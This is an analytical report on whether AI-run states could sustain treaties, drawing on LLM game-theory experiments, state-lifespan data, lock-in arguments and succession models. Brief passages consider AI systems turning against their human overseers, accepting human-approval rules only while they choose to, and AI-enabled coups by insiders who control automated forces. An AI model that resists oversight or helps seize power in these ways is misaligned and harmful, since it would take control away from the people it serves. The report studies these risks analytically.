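*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the grim-trigger threshold was again 0.5. Each tournament began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the models' prompt included this figure. The discount factor was therefore above the threshold in the first two settings and below it in the third.

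| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the formula predicts, but OpenAI's model did not. At the 75% setting, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while the OpenAI model had disappeared by the third phase. Two older models showed a similar but smaller contrast. When the chance of an ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

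The table should be read with some caution because each tournament ran only once and the models faced a changing mix of opponents. Matches at the 75% setting also lasted only about 1.3 rounds on average, so there was little time to retaliate, and GPT-4o mini's 96% mostly reflects that it opened by cooperating. Even so, a fall from 77% to 2% is hard to put down to chance.

Results from other designs are mixed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* reran Dal Bó's dice experiment with six language models. When the chance of another round was zero, one half and three quarters, the models cooperated 33%, 38% and 38% of the time, whereas cooperation among Dal Bó's students had roughly quadrupled over the same range. The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98% of the time in all three settings, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, even at three quarters,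 where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium. Describing the same game differently also changed the results. Claude 3.5 always cooperated when told that the chance of another round was zero, but cooperated 37.5% of the time when told that the game had one round.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, review earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also barely responded to the chance of continuing. In their own experiment, 234 people played repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Its play resembled tit for tat, although it punished defection for longer than people did. This behavior is promising in a treaty partner, but the experiment tested only one continuation chance, so it doesn't show how the model would play if another round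 were less likely.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did vary the chance of another round, and it tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models played each of four games only once, all but the oldest model nearly always defected. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, repeating the games raised the average payoff from 7% to 59%. In the prisoner's dilemma, setting the chance of another round at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 made no difference.

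This result fits the theory, although it looks like more evidence of insensitivity. The payoffs in that game put the grim-trigger threshold at 0.5, and the stricter threshold, which allows for doubt about the other side, at about 0.67. All three settings meet both thresholds, so a player who follows the formula has no reason to behave differently between them. The sharp difference between single and repeated games is more informative. When players met new partners each round and saw their records, they cooperated more when the chance of continuing was lower, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

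*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99). Its models could give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, and they shared gossip about who had done so. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose, most clearly the reasoning models. Together with the Gemini results, this suggests that capable models often respond when the future goes from counting for almost nothing to counting almost fully, although the failures of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show that reasoning alone does not guarantee this.

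Some cooperation in these games does not depend on expecting future rounds. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Claude 3.5 kept cooperating when told that the chance of another round was zero. A state run by such a system might keep its agreements even while collapsing, because fear of retaliation would not be its reason for keeping them. Its rivals could not infer from this restraint that it was patient, and a theory based on discount factors would predict its behavior poorly.

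However, models that behave well in simple games may not do so in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 9 open-ended and 12 with a deadline. On an escalation scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was near 850 in both cases. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn. A random accident built into the simulation escalated this to all-out war.

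A known end date should produce the change seen in GPT-5.2, since nobody can punish an attack made on the last turn. But Payne did not vary the deadlines separately from the scenarios. Several scenarios also made defeat at the deadline final, which gives a losing side a reason to gamble however patient it is.

The games are better evidence about AI-run states than the questions about money, because they involve a choice between restraint and breach. In several of them, the model was also prompted to maximise its points. Those games therefore show how a system pursues an assigned goal when the future is uncertain, which is roughly the position of an AI that governs for human principals. They are weak evidence about a system with goals of its own, and losing points in a game has no real consequences.

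### When many systems govern together

So far this report has assumed that an AI-run state has a single discount factor. A real one might divide its decisions among many systems, and a group can lack a consistent time preference even if every member has one. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2015) proves this. Suppose the members of a group discount at constant but different rates and must choose a common stream of payoffs. If the group always follows its members when they all agree, and no single member dictates the result, its choices will be inconsistent over time. Voting does not solve the problem, because the group may prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A.

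Suppose, for example, that a group has two members, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and decides by averaging their valuations. They can have 10 now or 14 next round. The average weight on next round is 0.7, which makes the 14 worth 9.8, so they take the 10. If the same choice is ten rounds away, the impatient member gives almost no weight to either option, so the patient member's view prevails and the group plans to wait for the 14. When the tenth round arrives, the impatient member's valuation counts in full again and the group takes the 10, even though neither member has changed its mind.

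*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which about three quarters of the people choosing on behalf of others favoured the present in this inconsistent way, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

The danger for a treaty is that the government sincerely supports it until it has to be kept. In the earlier hard case, a breach gains 38 once and costs 2 in every later round, so restraint is worth keeping if the weights on all later rounds add up to at least 19. If two AI systems with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.96 govern jointly, their weights add up to 1 and 24. The average of 12.5 is too low, so the government would breach today. But when it considers a breach ten rounds from now, the patient system's weights dominate the average, and the corresponding total is about 24. The government will therefore favour a treaty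 that takes effect in ten rounds, and break it as soon as it does. A rival that knew how the government was put together would expect the breach.

Mixed patience can also help. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.98, the totals are 9 and 49. Their average of 29 is enough to support restraint in every round, although the less patient system would breach if it governed alone. Inconsistency is harmful when the group's patience is below the threshold for choices it makes today but above it for choices in the distant future.

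The theorem does not apply if all the systems discount at the same rate, including zero. Copies of one model might meet that condition, but copies with different instructions might not, since prompts easily shifted the choices that Mazyaki and colleagues recorded. Systems with no pure time preference can also discount differently if one of them expects to be retired next year and cares only about what happens before then. A government could restore consistency by letting one system make the final decisions, or by making its treaties very hard to reopen. If a single system were in charge, the state's patience would depend entirely on that system's settings and on whoever could change them.

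## Collapse and takeover: how long an AI-run state might last

An AI-run state that values later payoffs as much as present ones can still lose the chance to collect them. In a collapse, the governing institutions stop working and nobody takes them over intact. In a conquest, an outside power takes control of the territory. In an internal seizure of power, people or AI systems inside the state remove the government without its consent. Soldiers have often done this, but in an AI-run state, an official who controls the governing systems could also do it, or the systems themselves could turn against the humans they serve.

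After any of these events, the benefits of the other side's restraint go to someone else or to no one. A government that cares nothing about what happens under its conquerors or usurpers should include the full hazard in its discount rate. One that cares about its people may still value peace under their next rulers, in which case it should include only part of the hazard. The next section covers orderly replacement, where the size of that part matters most.

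Only conquest by third parties adds to the hazard. If state A conquers state B while the two have a treaty, the conquest is itself the breach, and the payoffs already include it. A's gain is the temptation payoff, and B's loss is the payoff for holding back alone. In a world of exactly two states, the danger of conquest would appear entirely as a larger temptation.

### Secure rulers and insecure ones

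The same hazard affects how a government treats its own subjects. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who is secure in office has an "encompassing interest" in the country. Such a ruler expects to tax it for decades and loses by ruining it, because ruined people produce less. A ruler who expects to be gone next year bears almost none of that loss and gains more by taking everything now.

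Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence in a series of models, each less favourable to humans than the last. The system wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. At first, a human government can punish theft, and if it loses less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the system buys the zinc instead. Next, nobody can punish the system, but people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less, which limits how much each system takes. Then people can no longer leave. The system now has Olson's motive, and it taxes moderately if its discount factor meets the condition given earlier. It may even gain by binding itself to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trust the limit produce more.

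A superintelligence could presumably make its own zinc, but Thompson argues that its computing power has better uses, so it gains by leaving mundane work to people. This holds only while human output is worth more than the land and energy people use up. If machines became cheaper to run than people are to feed, even a patient state would have no tax base to protect.

Hazard can make seizure more profitable than taxation even when the tax base is valuable. Suppose moderate taxes bring in 1 a year, while seizing everything brings in 20 at once and leaves a ruined economy that yields 0.2 a year. Seizure gains 19 now and loses 0.8 in every later year. A ruler with no pure time preference will tax only if its hazard is at most about 4.1% a year. A richer population needs a more secure ruler to be safe, because there is more to seize. If seizure brings in 50 instead of 20, the limit falls to 1.6%.

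Backup copies provide little of this security, because an AI system forced into exile loses all its tax revenue, just as a deposed king does, even if every copy survives. Thompson's model assumes much of this security, since it concerns a ruler with no serious rivals.

Thompson's bleakest model fits a world of several AI powers better. In it, many systems compete, each with a tenuous claim on what people produce and a single chance to take it. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. A system that wants more has to pay in advance. This also takes patience, but only until delivery. If the trade is worth 10 to the system, ignoring the humans is worth 8, and delivery takes six months, the system will pay at any hazard up to about 45% a year. So even a fairly insecure ruler could have reason to trade, provided it cannot force people to work.

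### How often states have ended

The record of human-run states gives a starting point for estimating the hazard. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, an essay on how quickly donors should spend their money, cites the researcher Anders Sandberg for a 0.5% annual chance that a nation ceases to exist. The essay doesn't describe the sample behind this figure or define what counts as ceasing to exist. At a constant 0.5% a year, a state would last 200 years on average, with an even chance of lasting 139 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. A separate analysis of historical crises, mentioned on the website Resilience, found almost the same average lifespan, 201 years.

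The discounting formula assumes that the risk of a state ending does not change with its age, which an average cannot show. Samuel Arbesman's study of the lifespans of empires found this constant risk. By Resilience's account, the 42 empires in the study were as likely to end in their first year as in their hundredth.

Scheffer and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, using a larger sample, 324 pre-modern states from five millennia. They used survival analysis, a method also used to study human ageing, to measure how many of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's summary of the study. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries but then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia.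 The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas, and it appeared in both of the study's databases.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. A sample of 42 is small enough to miss a moderate rise in risk. A state also has to survive for a while before it can become an empire, so a list of empires leaves out many states that failed early.

*Cliophysics*, a statistical study of how long African political regimes last, found yet another pattern among more recent states. In some countries, the risk of regime change started high, fell and levelled off, then rose again. The study attributes the early risk to unrest in a newly formed state, which fades as the government wins over or sidelines its opponents. Most countries with this U-shaped pattern scored badly on an index of state fragility, while other African countries followed different patterns.

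This disagreement matters because every AI-run state would be young. If Scheffer and colleagues' pattern held, such states would start out safer than average and grow less patient over their first two centuries. Under the U-shaped pattern, they would be least patient at the start, while negotiating their first treaties. I find the U-shaped pattern more plausible for a new and contested form of government, though neither dataset contains anything like an AI-run state.

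Two states at the historical average have a combined hazard of 1% a year. At that rate, restraint holds in every case in the earlier table except the hard one, where a breach is very tempting and punishment takes ten years. The limit on the combined hazard is 0.51% a year in the hard case and 2.9% in the next strictest. For restraint to hold in the hard case, each state's hazard would have to fall to about 0.25% a year, roughly half the historical rate.

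### How far the past is a guide

These figures depend on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which documents one of the databases behind the study of ageing states, defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them by force. Such a state can outlive many governments. A general who deposes the president but keeps the army and the tax office has arguably not ended the state. The rate at which states end therefore probably understates a government's risk of losing power.

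The causes that ended past states may not apply to AI-run states either. *Retrodicting the Rise, Spread, and Fall of Large-Scale States* simulates the agrarian states of the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states break up when population growth leaves too few elite positions, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals strong enough to invade them, and all collapse from within.

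Another model, from *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014), treats a state as factions that can either accept the status quo or rebel at some loss to themselves. In this model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. If this also holds for AI-run states, a government that looks very strong might be a poor treaty partner because it could suddenly collapse.

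Societies today differ in many ways from the pre-modern states in the sample, as the University of Exeter acknowledges in its account of the ageing study. Scheffer replies that the old mechanisms remain relevant, and that perceived unfairness and scarcity can still drive people to violence. This is persuasive for modern human societies, but less so for a state whose soldiers and officials are machines, because discontented people would then need some other way to bring the government down.

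### The case for very durable AI-run institutions

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument that AI could make institutions last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not claim that anyone will do this. For the longest lifespans, it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

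Part of the argument is about how an institution could preserve its goals, which a later section discusses. The rest is about disruption and covers the ways governments have fallen.

The first is rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between coups that the state's essential supporters join or do not oppose and uprisings that succeed despite those supporters' opposition. Human rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might change sides. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, including producing energy and commanding the armed forces, a ruler would have no such supporters to lose. Rebels would then have to defeat the state's forces outright, which would be very hard if the state could produce as many loyal systems as it needed.

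Cheap surveillance makes rebellion even harder. At the extreme, a separate AI system could watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost $10 an hour to rent computing power that matched or exceeded a human brain's. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched. They also report that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten more years at those rates, the cost would be between $300 and $15,000 a year. They think much less surveillance could be enough, as long as the institution in power stopped others from building powerful weapons or leaving for parts of space beyond its control.

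An institution can protect itself against accidents by keeping copies of its software and records, along with the resources it needs to rebuild, in many places, so that no local disaster destroys them all. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how much this helps. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing three copies in the same year is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Any fixed number of copies will eventually be lost together, but the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time to leave a real chance of surviving forever. This means adding a fixed number of copies each time the institution's age doubles.

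That leaves disasters that strike everywhere at once. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Spread evenly, that is 0.0001% a year, about 5,000 times below the limit in the hard case. Ord's figure would be too low for an ordinary state, because lesser disasters have brought down governments without threatening humanity. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, and an AI-run state with nuclear power or large energy reserves could keep its machines running through several dark years. It could get through lesser disasters of this kind in the same way.

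All of this assumes that the AI systems are and remain loyal. Finnveden and colleagues treat that as the less certain part of their case, and they say that giving AI systems the intended goals is an unsolved problem.

Restraint between states requires far less stability than they claim is feasible. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a hazard of no more than about 0.00001% a year. Each party to the hard bargain can have a hazard of up to 0.25% a year, more than 20,000 times higher. The argument could therefore be badly wrong about millions of years and still hold for the few centuries that matter for a treaty.

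### When no state is dominant

Finnveden and colleagues' argument about disruption applies to an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". They list foreign attack among the main reasons past states fell. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's Reich, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues respond that this danger would disappear if the world had a single government or something close to it.

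States that need to restrain one another can't use that response. Retaliation deters a state from breaking a treaty only if the other side can harm it, and a state that others can seriously harm isn't dominant. An institution beyond challenge would be very secure, but nobody could hold it to a treaty.

Other parts of the argument are also weaker when there are several powers. An enemy can look for every backup site and attack them together, whereas accidents strike them separately. Surveillance at home reveals little about a weapons programme abroad. Competition may also make the AI systems less reliable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods to make its systems loyal, because it could ban rival systems that were more capable but less safe. A state with competitors might fall behind if it used those methods.

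The protections against accidents and natural disasters mostly survive, and so does much of the protection against popular revolt. Whether AI-run states would last longer than human ones therefore depends largely on how dangerous AI-run states are to each other.

An AI-run state's rivals might not be very dangerous to it. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that a lasting balance of power is possible without a single dominant state if the world is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory is much easier and requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Even a weak state could then keep what it had. MacAskill's most plausible example is in space. If an established power can easily defend a star system, whoever settles one first might keep it indefinitely.

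MacAskill concedes that earlier periods of defence-dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until attackers found ways to overcome them. But a treaty doesn't need permanent defence-dominance. A new offensive technology would expose both parties at once, so it counts only once in their total hazard. If losing defence-dominance meant falling to a third power soon afterwards, the hard case would require it to last about two centuries on average, even if the parties faced no other hazard. Castles arguably kept their advantage that long, but trenches clearly did not. Two centuries of defence-dominance is also hard to expect while technology is changing quickly, though it might be more realistic after most major technologies have been invented. MacAskill's argument does require the defender's advantage to last until then.

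Strong defences also change the payoffs, sometimes for the worse. Suppose they blunt retaliation in the hard case, so that mutual breach is worth 2 instead of 1. The highest tolerable hazard then falls from 0.51% to 0.26% a year, because the punishment for a breach is milder. But if the temptation was to seize territory, strong defences also reduce the temptation. If it falls from 41 to 5, the tolerable hazard rises to 4.1%. Defence-dominance therefore supports promises not to invade much better than promises not to develop a dangerous technology, because strong defences may not reduce the gain from developing it.

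Strong borders do not prevent collapse or a coup either. In the simulation of agrarian states, neighbours annex about 70% of states, but perfect defences would remove less than 70% of the hazard, because many of the annexed states would have collapsed later if their neighbours had left them alone. The largest simulated empires were nearly safe from invasion, yet they did not last correspondingly longer.

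MacAskill also describes an arrangement that would make patience much less important. Two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to uphold a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm this. Neither government could then easily break the treaty, even if it expected to fall soon. This would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had no hidden forces outside the agreement.

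### Why the hazard could be higher than in the past

Finnveden and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect more upheaval. Wars and shifts in power come largely from social processes and technical progress, and AI that thinks faster than people would accelerate both. If a century's worth of such events took place in ten years, the historical rate of 0.5% a year would rise to 5%, and two states would have a combined hazard of 10% a year. With a ten-year response lag, that exceeds the 6.9% limit for even a mild temptation. The agreements at risk would be those whose enforcement did not speed up as much. Such turmoil would also give governments strong reasons to make themselves more secure, so the hazard might not stay high.

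Coups may become easier as well. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. Traditional plotters need help from many people, any of whom may refuse or inform on them. If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 8%. If automated forces reduce the number to three, the chance is 86%. Suppose someone starts a plot every fifty years on average, and every plot that stays secret succeeds. The annual chance of a successful coup then rises from about 0.15% to 1.7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much plotters' need for many accomplices has protected governments.

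This can be compatible with the argument that loyal machines make coups impossible, because it matters whom the machines are loyal to. Forces that always obey the legitimate government would defeat a mutiny by anyone else, but forces that obey whoever holds certain credentials, or whoever last changed their instructions, would obey a usurper just as reliably. Automation would then protect the government from the public and from ordinary soldiers but leave it exposed to a few insiders. The overall risk of a coup could rise or fall, since far fewer people would be in a position to attempt one, but each would have a much better chance of succeeding.

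A government could restore some of the old protection by requiring many separate people or independent systems to approve any change to its forces' instructions. Such approvals take time, and an AI-run state might be reluctant to accept the delay while its rivals are arming. And if the AI systems govern in pursuit of their own goals, a rule requiring human approval protects the state only as long as the systems accept it.

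Identical systems can also fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation assumes that copies fail independently, which is reasonable for fires and broken disks but not for a software flaw that every copy shares. If three copies each have an independent 5% annual risk of failure, and a shared flaw has a 0.5% annual chance of disabling them all, the total risk of losing all three is about 0.51% a year, nearly all of it from the flaw. A thousand more copies would barely reduce it. In the hard case, this risk would use up the entire limit before the partner's hazard was counted.

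The same applies to loyalty. Human soldiers differ, so an argument or bribe that wins over one will usually fail with many others. Identical AI soldiers might all refuse an illegal order, or all obey it. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They suspect that centralised power could allow some attacks to cause worldwide problems that would not arise in a more decentralised world.

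Uniformity does make repairs easier, because a correction that works for one copy works for all. A state could instead run several different designs and have them check each other. It would then have to establish the loyalty of each design separately, and a disagreement between them could become a struggle for power. Human governments have long accepted a similar risk by keeping rival security services.

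When two states run on the same model, a shared flaw counts only once in their total hazard if it affects both at the same time, but it may not. A state that finds a weakness in its own systems has also found one in its rival's. This tempts it to breach, because it can quietly repair its own systems and exploit its rival's.

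## Succession: whether the next government keeps the bargain

Most governments lose power without a collapse, a coup or a conquest. In a succession, a party loses an election, an old ruler dies, or engineers switch on a new model, and the state keeps its borders, army and treaties. Even dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator in office. Counting every change of government as an ending would make states look far less patient than they are, since a prime minister who expects to lose office within three years may still care a good deal about peace in the fourth year.

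How much that fourth year counts depends on the residual weight, w, which is the value today's government puts on a payoff under a successor, as a share of the payoff's value if nothing had changed. The weight is close to 1 for a president who cares only about the country and trusts the opposition to run it, and 0 for a ruler who cares only about the pleasures of office. That ruler places no value on payoffs that come after an election defeat, just as if the country had been invaded.

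### What a handover adds to the discount rate

Suppose successions come at a rate s, and each one multiplies the value of later payoffs by w. During a short interval Δ, the chance of a handover is about sΔ. A later payoff keeps its full value with probability 1 − sΔ and a share w of it with probability sΔ, so on average it keeps

1 − sΔ + wsΔ = 1 − s(1 − w)Δ.

Over a time t, these factors multiply to e^(−s(1 − w)t), just as the chances of survival did earlier. Succession therefore adds s(1 − w) to the effective discount rate.

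If a government has a 20% yearly hazard of succession and gives payoffs under its successor a residual weight of 0.8, succession adds 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, to its yearly discount rate. With a residual weight of zero, succession would add all 20 points. An AI-run state that installs a new governing model every six months has two successions a year. If each model gives payoffs under the next a weight of 0.99, succession adds 2 × 0.01, or 2 points, so this state discounts the future less even though it changes its government ten times as often.

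Two percentage points are still too many for the hardest bargains. When the temptation is 41 and punishment takes ten years to begin, restraint fails once the total rate exceeds 0.51% a year. A state that replaced its model every six months would need a residual weight of about 0.9975 to stay under that limit, even if nothing else threatened either side. If punishment began within a year, the limit would be 5.1%, and both of these governments would stay under it.

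Turnover does much less damage to patience when power swings back and forth than when each government moves further from the last. The formula assumes that every handover takes a further cut from the value of future payoffs, so with a residual weight of 0.8 about half the value is left after three. That suits a line of AI models in which each differs a little more from the original, but not two parties that take turns. Suppose a party values payoffs in full when it governs and at 0.8 when its opponent does. In the distant future either is equally likely to be in office, so turnover leaves a payoff with about 0.9 of its value however far off it is. With handovers at 20% a year, such a party could keep restraint in the hard case as long as all other hazards came to no more than 0.46% a year, only slightly less than the 0.51% it could bear if it never left office. If each handover took a further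 cut, the loss would compound at about 4% a year, which would rule restraint out.

### Whether the punishment outlives the government

A government that cares deeply about its successors may still breach a treaty if those successors will not suffer for it. Suppose state B offers every new government in state A a fresh start. What happens after the handover is then the same whether or not the old government kept the treaty. Only punishment that arrives before the old government leaves can deter it, even if its residual weight is 1.

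Let q be the chance that a breach today still makes a difference after a handover. Punishment after a handover falls on the successor, so it deters today's government only if it continues and today's government cares about it. A handover therefore multiplies the deterrent by qw, and succession adds s(1 − qw) to the discount rate. The table gives this addition in percentage points per year.

| Government | q = 1 (punishment always continues) | q = 0.5 | q = 0 (always a fresh start) |
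|---|---|---|---|
| 20% yearly hazard of succession, w = 0.8 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| New model every six months, w = 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 200 |

The second row shows how much an AI-run state's discount rate would depend on its rivals. If they treated each new model as a new government with a clean record, the rate would rise from 2% to 200%, even though the state cared about the future as much as before.

Forgiveness lowers q, and so does a successor that is going to break the treaty anyway, because good conduct now would earn nothing later. Handovers in B also raise A's discount rate, because a new government there may not know or care what A did. They add s(1 − q), where s is now the rate of succession in B. A's residual weight does not affect this term.

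B has reason to forgive a breach when A's government changes, because mutual breach hurts B too and the change gives it an occasion to stop punishing. But if A's outgoing government expects this, it may as well breach before it leaves office. Under international law, treaties normally bind the state and not just the government that signed them, so the new government inherits responsibility for the breach. That does not make B willing to continue a punishment that also hurts B. B might instead forgive a successor only once it has given up the gains from the breach, for example by returning territory or dismantling a weapon. This would deter an outgoing government that wanted the gains to last, but not one that would have used them up by the time it left office.

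Punishment that carries over to successors can deter a breach even by a government that knows when it will leave office. Suppose a government leaves at the end of the current round, its successors will keep the treaty if it does, and later handovers have no effect. With the standard payoffs, the government gains 2 now from a breach, and its successors lose 2 in every later round. If the discount factor is 0.9, the weights on those later rounds add up to 9, so the total loss is 18. The government holds back if it counts at least a ninth of that loss, which is a residual weight of about 0.11. In the hard case, with a discount factor of 0.96, the gain is 38 and the loss is 48, so the residual weight must be about 0.79 or higher. If successors were not punished for earlier breaches, the government would breach before leaving in both cases. Its rivals could work this out in advance, so restraint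 in earlier rounds would be at risk too.

### Governments that dislike their successors

Residual weight can be negative. For example, an AI system might govern to protect forests and expect its successor to clear them. Peace under the successor would mean more clearing, so the present system would prefer the successor not to have peace.

Suppose the state faces a 2% yearly hazard of collapse, so it lasts 50 years on average. A hostile successor takes over at a hazard of 10% a year and rules until the state collapses. The present government can then expect to rule for about 8 of those years and its successor for about 42. If the present government values a peaceful year at 1 under its own rule and −0.5 under the successor, the future of peace is worth 8.3 − 20.8, or −12.5. It would therefore prefer permanent retaliation to continued peace, and would breach the bargain even if the breach itself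 gained it nothing.

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in public debt. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a government that wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want to spend more. By borrowing, it can partly constrain its successor, which will have less to spend because it must repay the debt. If the conservative government is the more stubborn of the two, as the model defines stubbornness, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. Public spending ends up between the levels that the two governments would have chosen if each had ruled throughout.

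In Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), governments alternate through elections and disagree about which of two public goods to buy. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of losing the next election and values its opponent's spending at half the value of its own. If it borrows 1 and spends it now, it gets 1. Repayment takes 1 from the next budget, a loss it values at only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. It will therefore borrow more than a planner who valued both budgets alike. Alesina and Tabellini find that debt grows with the disagreement between the parties and with the chance of losing office, which correspond to 1 − w and s, the two quantities multiplied together in the discount rate.

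Like a loan, a breach gives the government a gain now and leaves the cost to whoever comes next. It can also limit a successor's choices. A hawkish government that expected a dovish one to follow could test a forbidden weapon in its last months. The rival would rearm, and the doves would have to rearm in turn, although they would rather have kept the limit. Doves could do the reverse by destroying missiles that a hawkish successor would need years to rebuild, so a government's wish to constrain its successor can sometimes favor restraint.

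The parallel fails in one respect, because a government cannot run up large debts if lenders expect its successors to refuse to pay, whereas treaties have no such safeguard. If successors inherit no punishment, a breach becomes less useful for constraining them but more attractive for the breaching government's own gain. Both economic models are also purely theoretical and concern budgets, so they do not show how often outgoing governments sabotage treaties.

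### How members with short terms can keep a long bargain

Short terms may be less dangerous than the argument so far suggests, because organisations can lead their members to cooperate for longer than a single term would seem to allow. Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that belonging to an organisation with no end changes the incentives of people who will certainly leave it.

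In a small example, a council of ten is responsible for a treaty. Each member serves ten years, and one retires every year. Honest work, such as inspecting sites and refusing bribes, lowers a member's own payoff by 3 a year but raises the payoff of all ten members, including that one, by 1 each. A member who shirks for a year therefore gains 2 that year. Nothing can deter a member in the final year, so the council lets that member shirk. If anyone else shirks, all ten stop working for good.

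With nine members at work, the one in the final year receives 9 without working. A member in the ninth year could gain 2 by shirking but would lose that 9 a year later, so keeps working. Members with longer to serve have more to lose. The council therefore sustains nine tenths of its effort indefinitely, although no member looks more than ten years ahead. Members do the hard work when they are young and collect their reward just before they leave. Cremer similarly finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

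Game theorists call this an overlapping-generations game. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved that the players can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games* (Smith, 1992) proved several stronger versions.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022), where players retire one at a time and a newcomer replaces each one. For a long stretch after a newcomer arrives, everyone follows a pattern that gives the newcomer a good payoff while the others accept less. Then, for a shorter stretch, they all do whatever is best for the player who will retire next. This final reward gives the oldest player a reason to cooperate late in life, because if that player breaks the pattern shortly before it,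 the others impose a poor payoff instead. In the last rounds before the retirement, each player makes their best choice for that round alone, so nobody needs to enforce anything.

A younger player might breach the bargain just before the oldest retires. The others then wait for the retirement and punish the offender after the next newcomer joins. Turnover can even let the players achieve more. Young and old players weigh the same round differently, so they can trade payoffs across time. In Morooka's model, each generation can get a higher payoff than patient, infinitely lived players with equal discount factors could all get at the same time.

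Two states could imitate this if their leaders left office at different times. Shortly before A's leader retired, B would grant a valuable concession, unless A had committed a breach. This works only if the leader serves long enough for B to detect a breach before granting the concession. If B needs ten years to discover a secret weapons programme, a leader who serves for five can start one and still receive the concession. The organisation must also have no known end date, because cooperation would unravel backward from it.

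### What a new government knows about the past

All of this requires newcomers to know what happened before they arrived. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study rival organisations in which each newcomer takes over a predecessor's position and has the same preferences. If newcomers know nothing of the past, cooperation fails in many games. Predecessors can brief them, but when briefing is costly, nearly the full range of cooperation is possible only if members care about their successors. It also requires an unusual kind of punishment, which sometimes comes long after both the victim and the offender have left. Without such punishment, concern for successors may destroy cooperation that was otherwise possible. A high residual weight therefore does not guarantee restraint when punishment does not carry over.

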